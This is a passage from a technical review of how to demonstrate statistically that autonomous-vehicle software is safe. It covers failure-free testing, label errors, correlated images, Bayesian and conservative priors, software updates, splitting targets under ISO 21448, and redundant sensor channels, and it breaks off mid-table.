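A record can be accurate and still mislead because it lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks an automated car's planned manoeuvres and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger, and a log may record a failure without recording which kind it was. Their model does not account for wrong labels, although they describe how hard the labels are to obtain. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, testers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked.

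The method is deliberately pessimistic. It uses the prior that leaves the least confidence after the test, out of all the priors that fit what an assessor has said about the monitor. The missing detail makes no difference when the log contains no failures to classify.

After a single failure, taking the type of failure into account can greatly increase the number of further correct decisions needed to restore confidence. In one example, the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and requires 95 per cent confidence in a somewhat weaker claim. If the monitor fails after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an analysis that ignores the type of failure requires about 10¹⁰ more correct decisions to restore that confidence. An analysis that uses the type requires about 10¹³, provided the assessor can give a minimum probability for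 each type. Without such a minimum, no number of correct decisions is enough.

The gap arises because a sceptic could have believed that a good monitor practically never misses a danger. For that sceptic, one missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is bad, while a failure recorded without its type is much weaker evidence. Ignoring the type is therefore less cautious than using it, even in a method designed for caution. Where the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest. Their targets are illustrative and their priors are the most sceptical available, so little can be inferred from the size of the gap about an ordinary assessment.

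### Test images that misrepresent the road

In an invented example, the stop-sign detector misses 0.1 per cent of signs by day and 1 per cent at night. If 5 per cent of the test images were taken at night, it misses 0.145 per cent of the signs in the test. In a car that does 30 per cent of its driving at night, it misses 0.37 per cent, nearly twice the target. The detector passes the test slightly more than half the time with 100,000 images and almost every time with a million. The extra images remove the sampling uncertainty, but the estimated miss rate is still too low by more than half the true rate. Testing on 10,000 night images would have exposed this error, because the detector would have missed about 100 signs.

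A camera that takes 30 frames a second in a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour produces one about every half metre, so consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) count one useful frame per 1 to 10 metres driven. They call this an ad hoc assumption, and the range alone changes their estimate of the necessary data by a factor of ten.

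Statisticians describe the loss by an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise estimate. If a set of *n* images contains *m* of each sign, and the correlation between the outcomes for two images of the same sign is ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A test set of 100,000 images might show 10,000 signs ten times each. If the detector sees each sign in all ten of its images or in none, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 10,000. The detector may then miss only 5 signs, or 50 images, rather than 148 images. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 18,000. Adding ten more images of every sign would raise the effective size only to about 19,000, while adding ten images each of 10,000 new signs would double it.

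Longer runs do not remove doubts about independence either. Salako and Muhammad let the assessor give some weight to the possibility that each outcome depends on the one before. As a failure-free run gets longer, the worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a long spell of unusually easy conditions could also produce such a run.

Developers can also bias a test result by using the same data to choose a model and to measure its error rate. Kläs and colleagues require that the test data be unseen, meaning that nobody used them to train or optimise the model. Choosing between finished models breaks this rule as well. If 20 detectors each have a true miss rate of exactly 0.2 per cent of signs, each will miss about 200 on 100,000 images, give or take 14. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will miss only about 174 by chance. A developer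 who picks that detector and reports its result will understate its error rate, since it would miss about 200 again on new images.

Testing several models on the same images also raises the chance of a false pass, as repeating a test after useless repairs does. If 20 detectors have failure rates exactly at the allowed limit and their results are independent, at least one will pass a test at 95 per cent confidence 64 per cent of the time. Models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same images, which lowers this chance. Studying the failures and retraining until they disappear can raise it, because the developer may fix little beyond those images. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a model with one set of images and measuring its performance with another that nobody has looked at. If they are comparing a fixed list of finished models, they can instead divide α by the number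 of models.

### Use outside the tested scope

The test in the example covers stop signs on German streets, but some cars will cross the border, and authorities may introduce a new sign design. Kläs and colleagues give such use its own term. If *f* is the probability of a dangerous failure within the scope and *q* is the probability that the detector is operating outside it, then

probability of a dangerous failure ≤ f(1 − q) + q

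The *q* at the end stands alone because they assume the detector always fails outside its scope. They consider this assumption necessary because testers cannot representatively sample the infinitely many inputs outside the scope. The term does not cover situations within the scope that nobody has thought of.

In the example, *q* is 0.0005, so the detector must achieve 0.0015 within its scope to meet the overall target of 0.002. By the calculation above, the 100,000-image test then permits about 106 misses instead of 148, and only 25 if one label in 1,000 is also wrong. Testing on more images of German stop signs does not lower *q*.

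Changing the system can recover some of this allowance. Suppose a runtime check flags 85 of about 200 misses as doubtful, so that the car can slow down or use another method. After adjusting for sampling uncertainty, the researchers credit the check with catching 30 per cent of misses. A satellite-position check detects 99 per cent of the trips abroad, which make up half of the use outside the scope. With correct labels and both checks, the detector itself is allowed a failure probability of 0.0025, which is higher than the original target allowed. The researchers also recommend software that recognises unfamiliar images, but they decline to quantify its benefit because that would require a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

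The final sum is less certain than 99.99 per cent, because that confidence level applies only to the counted misses. The value of *q* comes from past vehicle locations, recorded images, the rate at which signs change, and expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues ask for pessimistic estimates and let *q* grow over time. If *q* is really 0.002 and the car has no position check, even a detector with no misses in a million images cannot be shown to meet the target.

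### Burton's case against relying on failure rates

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that a measured failure rate will typically not be enough to show that a learned component is safe. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs in a domain as complex as road traffic, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.
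2. Testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs.
3. Failures are not equally likely for all inputs.
4. The lower the target, the more exact the estimate has to be.

A sample can give a precise result even when it is small compared with the number of possible images. If testers draw 100,000 stop signs at random from real traffic, the precision depends on that number and hardly at all on how many other images are possible. Like a long drive on representative roads, random sampling also works when failures are unevenly distributed, and it requires no written description of traffic.

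The premises undermine direct measurement when they hold together. Most image collections are not random samples of future driving. If nobody knows how common night driving will be and the detector also fails ten times as often at night, the measured rate can be badly wrong, as in the example above. A lower target makes every such error more serious. A label-error rate of one in 1,000 is manageable when the target is 2 in 1,000, but it is 100 times a target of one in 100,000. Burton's conclusion therefore holds for very low targets and for collected datasets, but it is too strong for a modest target and a properly random sample, because direct measurement can work in that case.

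Burton proposes supplementing the failure rate with evidence about how failures arise. In this causal model, a shortcoming in the training data or the design leaves a weakness in the trained model, a triggering condition turns the weakness into a wrong output, and the output becomes a dangerous failure if later processing does not catch it. Developers can collect evidence at each step. For a pedestrian detector that fails to generalise, they can balance the training set, measure how well it covers the operational design domain, and compare the camera's detections with those of another sensor while driving. They can also examine how errors are distributed across frames, because a pedestrian missed in one frame is easy to restore from the frames on either side, but one missed in twenty consecutive frames may not be.

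This kind of evidence can reveal why a detector fails at night, which a single average cannot. Converting it into a failure rate is harder. Burton calls the step from measured properties to actual performance a "leap of faith", wants it to be as small as possible, and asks researchers to show that their methods reduce the overall rate of dangerous failures. The paper gives no figures for how small the leap can become. Showing that a good score for robustness or coverage predicts few failures on the road requires comparing such scores with directly measured failure rates, which developers lack for very rare failures.

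## Earlier evidence, prior confidence and software changes

Developers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, such as simulation results, years of experience with an earlier model, or a line-by-line check of a simple backup system. Bayesian statistics lets them express this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. A strong prior can make a test several times shorter. But the prior needs a justification, which a software update can remove if the earlier evidence no longer applies to the new version.

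### How a prior combines with test results

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the prior with a gamma distribution, which keeps the arithmetic simple. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its average failure rate is *a*/*b*. If the software fails *x* times in *t* hours of testing, and failures follow the Poisson model, the updated distribution is another gamma distribution with parameters

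*a* + *x* and *b* + *t*

The prior therefore works much like an earlier test with *a* failures in *b* hours. An assessor who starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000 expects one failure per 1,000 hours. After 9,000 hours without a failure, the assessor expects one failure per 10,000 hours.

Under a flat prior, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, all failure rates are equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the rate exceeds *A* is then e^(−*At*). Setting this equal to α gives *t* = −ln(α)/*A*, which is the failure-free formula again. Betschinske and colleagues trace the formula in ISO 21448 to Littlewood and Wright, who derived it using this Bayesian approach.

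The number is the same but its meaning differs. In the classical version, 95 per cent confidence means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test only 5 per cent of the time. In the Bayesian version, it means that someone who started with this prior should now be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below the limit.

Another common choice is Jeffreys' prior, with *a* = ½ and *b* = 0, which gives more weight to rates near zero:

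| Prior | Failure-free exposure at 95% | At 99% | Chance that a system at the limit passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.0/A | 4.6/A | 5% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9/A | 3.3/A | 15% |

Switching to Jeffreys' prior saves about a third of the testing at 95 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

Defenders of Jeffreys' prior can point out that it is a standard way to express ignorance, and that it gives the same answer whether engineers count failures per hour or hours per failure. A flat prior does not, because treating all failure rates as equally plausible makes some intervals between failures more plausible than others. Betschinske and colleagues nevertheless recommend the flat prior when there is no agreed way to include earlier knowledge. They object that Jeffreys' prior favours low rates and so violates the principle of indifference, which says that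 a person without information should spread belief evenly.

The flat prior is not neutral either. It gives rates between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour as much weight as rates between zero and one, and Littlewood and Strigini call it rather unrealistic. The better argument for using it in a safety case is that it limits the chance of a system passing by luck when it misses its target to 5 per cent, which a regulator can check without accepting anyone's beliefs about the failure rate.

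### An even chance of running as long again

With the flat prior, the probability that software runs for another *s* hours without a failure, after *t* hours without one, is

t / (t + s)

When *s* = *t*, this is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. It has a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000 hours and a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million. For a 95 per cent chance of survival, the period ahead can be at most one nineteenth as long as the test, or about 53 hours.

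Short predictions are therefore much easier to support than long ones. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, Bishop and colleagues use this in "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal for automated vehicles. The operator deploys in stages and at each stage predicts failure-free operation only for a limited period, which keeps the risk small early on. Safe operation in each stage then supports the next prediction.

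When a reliability claim covers a period far longer than the test, its support has to come almost entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an assessor must believe in advance to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion is a gamma distribution with *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837. Before the test begins, an assessor with this prior already gives the software a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raises that chance by four percentage points.

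Could other evidence justify such a strong belief? Littlewood and Strigini doubt it. Suppose a company has used the same development method *n* times and achieved the required reliability every time. Starting from ignorance about the method, the probability that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, this leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it depends on the new product resembling the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The company would also have to know that the earlier products were that reliable.

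Mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification have other weaknesses. The proof may contain an error, in which case the true failure rate could be anything. Even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expect a combination of good process, proof and testing to support somewhat, but not dramatically, stronger claims than testing alone. They accept that extremely reliable products exist. American telephone switches were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year, but people knew this only from long use of many copies.

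### Taking the worst prior that fits

A complete prior gives a probability for every range of failure rates. Few assessors can defend that much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the details they added for mathematical convenience can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the method from the monitor example, the assessor specifies only what the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior consistent with those specifications gives the most pessimistic result.

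Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to fatal accidents of automated cars. The developer wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its car is at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The calculation has four steps:

1. The developer aims for a car a hundred times safer than that, with a rate of at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Before any road test, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the developer has succeeded.
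2. Many priors fit this statement. In the worst one, the 90 per cent sits exactly at ε, the highest rate that the belief allows.
3. The other 10 per cent sits just above the human rate, *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A car there is unacceptable, but it is harder to expose by testing than any worse car.
4. Each failure-free mile makes the good case slightly more probable relative to the bad one. The test is long enough when the odds reach 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent.

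If θ is the assessor's initial confidence, the number of miles *n* follows from

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)) = 19

| Confidence before the test | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical test's failure-free formula requires 275 million miles. The conservative method can require much less driving because it also uses the assessor's confidence before the test. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47 per cent chance of causing no fatality in 69 million miles, so a test of that length has, by itself, only a 53 per cent chance of catching a car at the limit.

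The argument therefore depends on the 90 per cent prior confidence, which is hard to justify. By the formula for development methods above, the company would need eight earlier cars that all achieved a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatalities per mile. Confirming this rate for one car by driving would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations and the verification of simple safety subsystems as sources of confidence, but they say more research is needed on how to support strong enough beliefs.

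Failures change the result drastically. If the car causes one fatality and the assessor keeps the same initial belief, the same claim requires about 1.6 billion miles in total, compared with about 435 million under a flat prior. Under the worst prior, a good car now has a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, and a car that good would almost certainly not have caused the fatality.

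The method also cannot support any claim stricter than ε, however long the test, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate. The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for a different claim, that the software will handle the next *m* demands without failing, and this prior puts the probability in different places. An assessor who borrows the worst prior from another claim will get a result that is too favourable. The calculation also assumes independent tests, and the paper cites earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results significantly.

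### Belief that a system has no faults

Some software might have no dangerous faults at all, in which case it will never fail dangerously, however long people use it. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show why this matters for long lifetimes. If *P* is the probability that the program is perfect, and a faulty version fails with probability ϑ on each use, the probability of getting through *T* uses without a failure is

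P + (1 − P)(1 − ϑ)^T

The second term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, but the first does not change. In their example, a manufacturer sells a million cars, each of which makes 300 trips a year for ten years, for a total of three billion trips. Even if a critical system fails only once in a billion trips, the fleet has just a 5 per cent chance of never having a failure. A 90 per cent chance would require a failure probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per trip. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the system is perfect can directly conclude that the fleet has the same 90 per cent chance.

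Bertolino and Strigini find such confidence plausible for very simple programs that people have checked intensively, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. It can also be plausible for a particular kind of failure that a proof rules out. They add that being nearly certain a program is perfect does not indicate how bad it is if it does have a fault. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed a problem.

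This kind of belief is hard to hold about learned components. The stop-sign detector in the earlier example could miss 148 signs in 100,000 and still pass, so nobody would call it perfect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that the software in automated cars "cannot be expected to be fault-free", and sets a lower limit above zero on the rate of fatal events. If the probability of perfection is zero, only the second term of the formula remains, and confidence in failure-free operation approaches zero as the period of operation grows.

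Zhao and colleagues hope to recover some of the lost confidence by pairing the learned software with a simple, conventionally programmed subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers may well be able to verify that the subsystem can stop the car safely, but it is harder to ensure that it stops when it should. If it relies on the learned detector to find pedestrians, it will not stop for one the detector misses. An independent distance sensor would help, but the developer would need evidence about how often the sensor and the detector miss the same person.

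### After an update or a move to a new city

Zhao and colleagues also ask how much a failure-free record is worth after a change. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles from the example, and the developer releases version B. The assessor has some confidence φ that B is no worse than A. To make the same claim for B at 95 per cent, the developer needs:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles with version B |
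|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The same numbers apply if the software stays fixed and the car moves from city A to city B.

In the last row, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, although the assessor also has A's record and thinks B is probably at least as good. The assessor was 90 per cent confident that A had reached the safety goal, but for B has only the comparison with A, and driving A cannot remove the doubt about that comparison. By the same formula, B needs at least about 160 million miles, however long A's record is.

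An extremely long record for A eventually weakens the case for B. The best explanation for such a record is that A is almost incapable of a fatal accident, and the more exceptional A is, the more easily B can fall short of it. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao present a framework that applies the idea to a change of season. They imagine a car that has driven safely in winter and now has to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor is 80 per cent confident, separately for each season, that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. They report that, with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises confidence that the car meets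 the summer target from 0.844 to 0.899, where it levels off. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.

These confidence figures appear to be too high. The stated assumptions allow this prior:

| Weight | Failure probability in winter | In summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 0 | just above 10⁻³ |
| 10% | just above 10⁻³ | just above 10⁻³ |

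It meets all three conditions, yet it gives a confidence of 0.827 without the winter scenarios and 0.847 with them, so the worst-case confidence can be no higher than these values. The second row describes a car that always fails in winter, which is unrealistic, but replacing the 1 with a value just above 10⁻³ raises 0.847 only to 0.854. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof of their theorem, so it may depend on an unstated condition.

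Their exchange rate holds up better, since under this prior 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 160 summer ones. But, as in the "too good to be true" case, the confidence eventually falls instead of leveling off. It peaks at about 0.86 after some 2,200 winter scenarios.

The example also makes the transfer look easier than it usually is, because the car stays the same and the researchers leave software updates to future work. They support the 90 per cent figure by noting that difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. That is a reason to expect fewer failures in summer, but it does not establish the figure, and summer may bring other problems, such as more cyclists. Most of the final confidence came from the assessor's initial 80 per cent.

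For updates, ISO 21448 allows developers to use knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning that knowledge into a prior, and they warn that even a small change in a system can shift its behaviour considerably. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini say that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, and they see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

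A long record of improvement does not establish that a system is safe enough after its latest update. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability-growth models to 528 occasions when a human driver took over from one of Waymo's automated cars. Once corrected for their past errors, several models gave similar forecasts of the distance to the next takeover. The researchers consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe enough, because the latest update may have broken the trend and the model cannot reflect this until the next failure.

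Discarding all earlier evidence after each update would be wasteful. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the differences between simulation and real driving, recommends that developers work out which claims an update affects and collect new measurements for those. Identifying the affected claims is fairly easy when an update replaces a map display but much harder when it retrains a neural network, because retraining can change the network's response to any image. The survey proposes experiments that compare targeted with full retesting, counting the physical tests saved and the wrong verdicts that targeted retesting misses. Until such results exist, developers can only estimate how much risk they add by skipping tests.

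Evidence about one update also does not cover a series of updates. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on robots that repeatedly improve themselves, notes that a risk bound for one round of improvement is not a guarantee for the robot's lifetime. If each of 20 successive updates has an independent 1 per cent chance of being bad but passing its test, the chance that at least one such update is accepted is about 18 per cent.

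### The limit that updates set

Suppose that test results count only until the next relevant update, and that the fleet covers a distance *m* between updates. The failure-free formula requires 3.0/*A* at 95 per cent confidence. This distance must fit within *m*, so the lowest rate that the developer can demonstrate is

A = 3.0 / m

With 50 million test miles per release, the lowest rate that testing can demonstrate is 6 events per 100 million miles, and only if no events occur. That limit is more than five times the human rate of fatal events in the example above. The same distance is ample for more frequent events. For example, a criterion of one unintended braking per 10 million miles takes only 30 million miles to test.

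A larger fleet or less frequent updates would lower the limit, but driving for more years would not, because each release starts again from zero miles. If the developer covers 50 million miles a year and releases new software every month, each version gets about 4.2 million miles, and the limit rises to 72 events per 100 million miles.

Carrying over old evidence helps to the extent that it remains valid. If each update preserves a fraction *r* of the evidence gathered, the usable distance approaches *m*/(1 − *r*) over many releases. Preserving half the evidence doubles the usable distance compared with carrying nothing over. If 1,000 old scenarios count as 120 new ones, *r* would be 0.12 and the gain about 14 per cent, although that ratio comes from a change of season and may not hold for software.

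A strong prior can lower the limit further. After 50 million fatality-free miles, an assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the new release had reached the hundredfold safety goal can claim a rate below about 1.5 fatalities per 100 million miles, instead of 6. The lower limit is still above the human rate, and the assessor has to justify the 90 per cent confidence again for every release.

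## Splitting a target into smaller ones

A fleet can drive only so far between two software updates, which limits how rare an event its developer can test for. The developer can instead test for something more frequent. An injury from needless braking, for example, requires a needless braking, a car close behind and a driver who reacts too late, and each of these is far more common than the injury. Estimating them separately and multiplying the results takes much less data for each estimate than counting injuries directly. The annexes of ISO 21448 split the target in three ways: along the path from behaviour to harm, by trigger, or between redundant channels.

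### From harm back to behaviour

The emergency-braking example treated every needless braking as if it were a collision. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 also offers a finer calculation with three probabilities:

- *Exposure*, P(E), is the probability that a needless braking happens in circumstances where it can do damage, such as with another car close behind.
- *Lack of control*, P(C), is the probability that nobody then prevents the collision.
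- *Severity*, P(S), is the probability that the collision does harm as serious as the criterion specifies.

The acceptable rate of the behaviour follows from the acceptable rate of harm:

acceptable behaviour rate = acceptable harm rate / (P(E) × P(C) × P(S))

In an example with invented figures, the criterion allows one injury from needless braking per 100 million kilometres. Another car is close behind in 20 per cent of needless brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10 per cent of those cases, and 25 per cent of the collisions injure someone. Multiplying these rates gives one injury per 200 needless brakings, so the system can brake needlessly once per 500,000 kilometres and still meet the criterion. At 95 per cent confidence, the required failure-free test falls from 300 million kilometres to 1.5 million.

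Three probabilities have now replaced more than 298 million kilometres of driving. If each is actually 1.5 times as high as assumed, a car that just meets the new target injures people at 3.4 times the permitted rate. The formula includes no confidence levels for these probabilities. Betschinske and colleagues think this may be acceptable for setting a threshold, since many established benchmarks have none either, but they say including them would strengthen the argument.

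### Putze's objections

Putze doubts the standard's claim that field data already supply these probabilities, and criticises the formula for making each one depend only on the step before it. In the example, the 10 per cent might come from a study of ordinary traffic, where the car in front usually brakes for a reason that the driver behind can also see. Needless braking on a clear road takes that driver by surprise. If 30 per cent of drivers fail to react in time, there will be three times as many injuries as the criterion allows. The multiplication is exact only if each probability is conditional on everything that has happened so far, including that the braking was needless.

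The formula also links one behaviour to one harm, but the links can be much more complicated. In Putze's example of ice falling from a truck, a car that swerves to avoid the ice can hit a vehicle in the next lane, roll over or run into oncoming traffic, and a car that follows too closely can be hit by the ice. A developer who allows each dangerous behaviour the whole acceptable harm rate permits several times that rate in total.

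Exposure is also hard to estimate because an automated car partly creates the situations it meets. Putze and colleagues make this point about a risk model by de Gelder and colleagues, who estimated exposure from drives in which experienced people followed a prescribed route. Such data may be good enough for an emergency brake, since a person still drives the car and the brake acts only briefly. But a fully automated car chooses its own speed, lane and following distance. If it keeps strictly to the speed limit where other drivers don't, more of them will close up behind it, and the 20 per cent figure from human traffic will be too low. An update that changes the driving style can therefore invalidate the target for needless braking, even if the braking software stays the same.

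Putze's replacement begins one step earlier, with the triggering condition *T*, and continues through the hazardous behaviour *B* and the hazardous event *E* to the harm *H*. For each such chain, the developer calculates

P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(H given E, B and T)

and adds up the results for all chains. The sum is the probability of the harm, or an upper limit on it if several chains can occur at once. This repairs the logic but asks for more data. In Putze's overview, traffic data can supply the probability of the hazardous event, while test tracks and simulation can supply the system's reaction to a trigger. None of the three supplies the frequency of the trigger itself.

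### Splitting by trigger

A car can fail to brake for an obstacle only when there is one. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, build a target on this fact, and ISO 21448 has adopted their method. Their imagined car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road and has to stop for stationary objects. Its collision rate is

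collisions per km = objects per km × probability of missing an object

In their example, the target is at most one collision per 100,000 kilometres. Road statistics show less than one object per 100 kilometres, with confidence 1 − α₁, and tests show that the car misses fewer than one object in 1,000, with confidence 1 − α₂. Multiplying the two limits gives the target. Either limit could be wrong by chance, but the probability that at least one is wrong is at most α₁ + α₂, so the combined claim holds with confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂).

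The developer can divide this error budget in whatever way makes the testing cheapest. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate the effort for a stricter target, one collision per million kilometres at 90 per cent confidence, which they split into at most one object per 1,000 kilometres and at most one miss in 1,000. They assume that both true rates are half the permitted ones and want an 80 per cent chance of success in each test:

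| Error allowed for the miss rate | Objects to test | Error allowed for the object rate | Road to survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15,922 | 2% | 26,498 km |
| 5% | 19,439 | 5% | 19,443 km |
| 2% | 26,493 | 8% | 15,925 km |

A direct road test of the same claim, with a similar chance of passing, would take about five million kilometres. But finding 15,922 objects by driving would take about 32 million kilometres at the rate Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume, which is one object per 2,000 kilometres. The split therefore saves work only if the developer can get the objects without driving to find them. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments for the miss rate and public data for the object rate. The laboratory objects then have to resemble those on the road, because how often a system misses a foam block on a sunny track is poor evidence of how often it would miss a scrap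 of tyre at dusk.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a New Approach for Reducing the Safety Validation Effort*, similarly split needless braking into two steps. The system first falsely predicts a collision, and its decision logic then brakes in response to some of these false predictions. If the criterion is still one needless braking per 10 million kilometres, and at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, the car may make one false prediction per 100,000 kilometres. If we ignore the shared error budget, a developer can show this at 95 per cent confidence in 300,000 kilometres instead of 30 million.

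To support the "one in 100", the developer also needs about 300 false predictions that did not lead to braking. At one per 100,000 kilometres, the car must drive 30 million kilometres to produce them, so splitting the target no longer saves any driving. In the later review, Betschinske and colleagues discuss running the current software on recordings from earlier vehicles, which may already contain enough false predictions. The developer would have to show that the old recordings provoke the same mix of false predictions as new driving does, which the review lists as an open problem.

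Both examples also require the developer to know the trigger. Vaicenavicius and colleagues concede that if nobody understands how a system works, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for a rare combination of unfortunate conditions.

A car has some redundancy because it estimates the distance to an object several times as it approaches, and it crashes only if every estimate is too high. Suppose it makes three estimates, each of which is too high 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the car crashes once in a million approaches. If they always occur together, it crashes once in a hundred. Vaicenavicius and colleagues don't know how the errors are related, so they assume the worst case when arguing that a car is safe and allow for independence only when arguing that it is unsafe.

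### Two independent channels

A channel, in this context, is a sensor with its own software that can detect other road users without help from the rest of the system. If a car has two channels and brakes when either one detects a pedestrian, it misses the pedestrian only when both channels fail. Gottschalk and colleagues work out how much testing this could save. In their best case, the calculation goes as follows:

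1. Human drivers in Germany cause at most about one death per 250 million kilometres. The automated car should be ten times safer, and errors of perception may use up half of the permitted risk. This leaves a tolerable rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre.
2. At 95 per cent confidence, a failure-free test of the whole system takes 3.0 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁰), or 15 billion kilometres. With one useful camera frame per ten metres, that is 1.5 trillion frames.
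3. If two channels fail independently, each with probability *p*, both fail with probability *p*². Each may therefore fail with probability √(2 × 10⁻¹⁰), which is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per kilometre, or about once in 70,000 kilometres.
4. The two channel tests share the 5 per cent error budget, so each must reach 97.5 per cent confidence. That takes 3.7 / (1.4 × 10⁻⁵), or about 261,000 kilometres per channel. Together they need 522,000 kilometres, or 52 million frames.

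The number of frames falls by a factor of almost 29,000. For three channels, Gottschalk and colleagues give 1.54 million frames, although they seem to have left out the stricter confidence level that three tests require. Using that level raises the number to about 2.1 million.

The size of the saving depends on the length of road that counts as one trial. Here a trial is one kilometre, so two errors in the same kilometre count as a joint failure even if they happen 900 metres apart. If a trial were a single frame, the same formula would give 5 million frames instead of 52 million, but the developer would have to claim that errors in one frame are independent of errors in the next.

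Redundancy also makes it harder to meet a target for needless braking. If either channel can trigger the brakes, and each does so needlessly once per 10 million kilometres, the car brakes needlessly about once per 5 million kilometres. Requiring both channels to agree before the car brakes would prevent most of this needless braking, but then a miss by either channel is enough to cause a collision. With three channels, the car can brake when any two agree.

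### What a small correlation costs

The saving disappears quickly if the channels tend to fail together. The correlation ρ between their failures is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the channels always fail at the same time. When each channel fails with probability *p*, the definition is

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for the probability that both fail gives *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Because *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost 1, and so

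system failure ≈ ρp + p²

With *p* = 10⁻⁴, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | ρp | p² | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 99-fold |
| 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7-fold |

A correlation of 0.01, which most fields would consider negligible, makes it about 100 times more likely here that both channels fail. This is because ρ is roughly the probability that the second channel fails when the first one has failed. That probability is 1 in 100 when ρ is 0.01, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the channels fail independently.

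For the best case above, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.01 raises the requirement from 52 million frames to 36.9 billion. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 2.2 trillion, so the developer would do better to test the whole system directly.

### Experiments with pairs of networks

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured how strongly the errors of real neural networks are correlated. They trained small image classifiers on two public collections, using the handwritten letters from EMNIST and the small colour photographs of animals and machines from CIFAR10, which are sorted into ten classes. They varied whether the two networks in each pair learned from the same images or from separate halves of the collection, whether they had the same architecture, and whether their random starting values were generated by the same method. They trained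 every combination ten times.

| | EMNIST | CIFAR10 |
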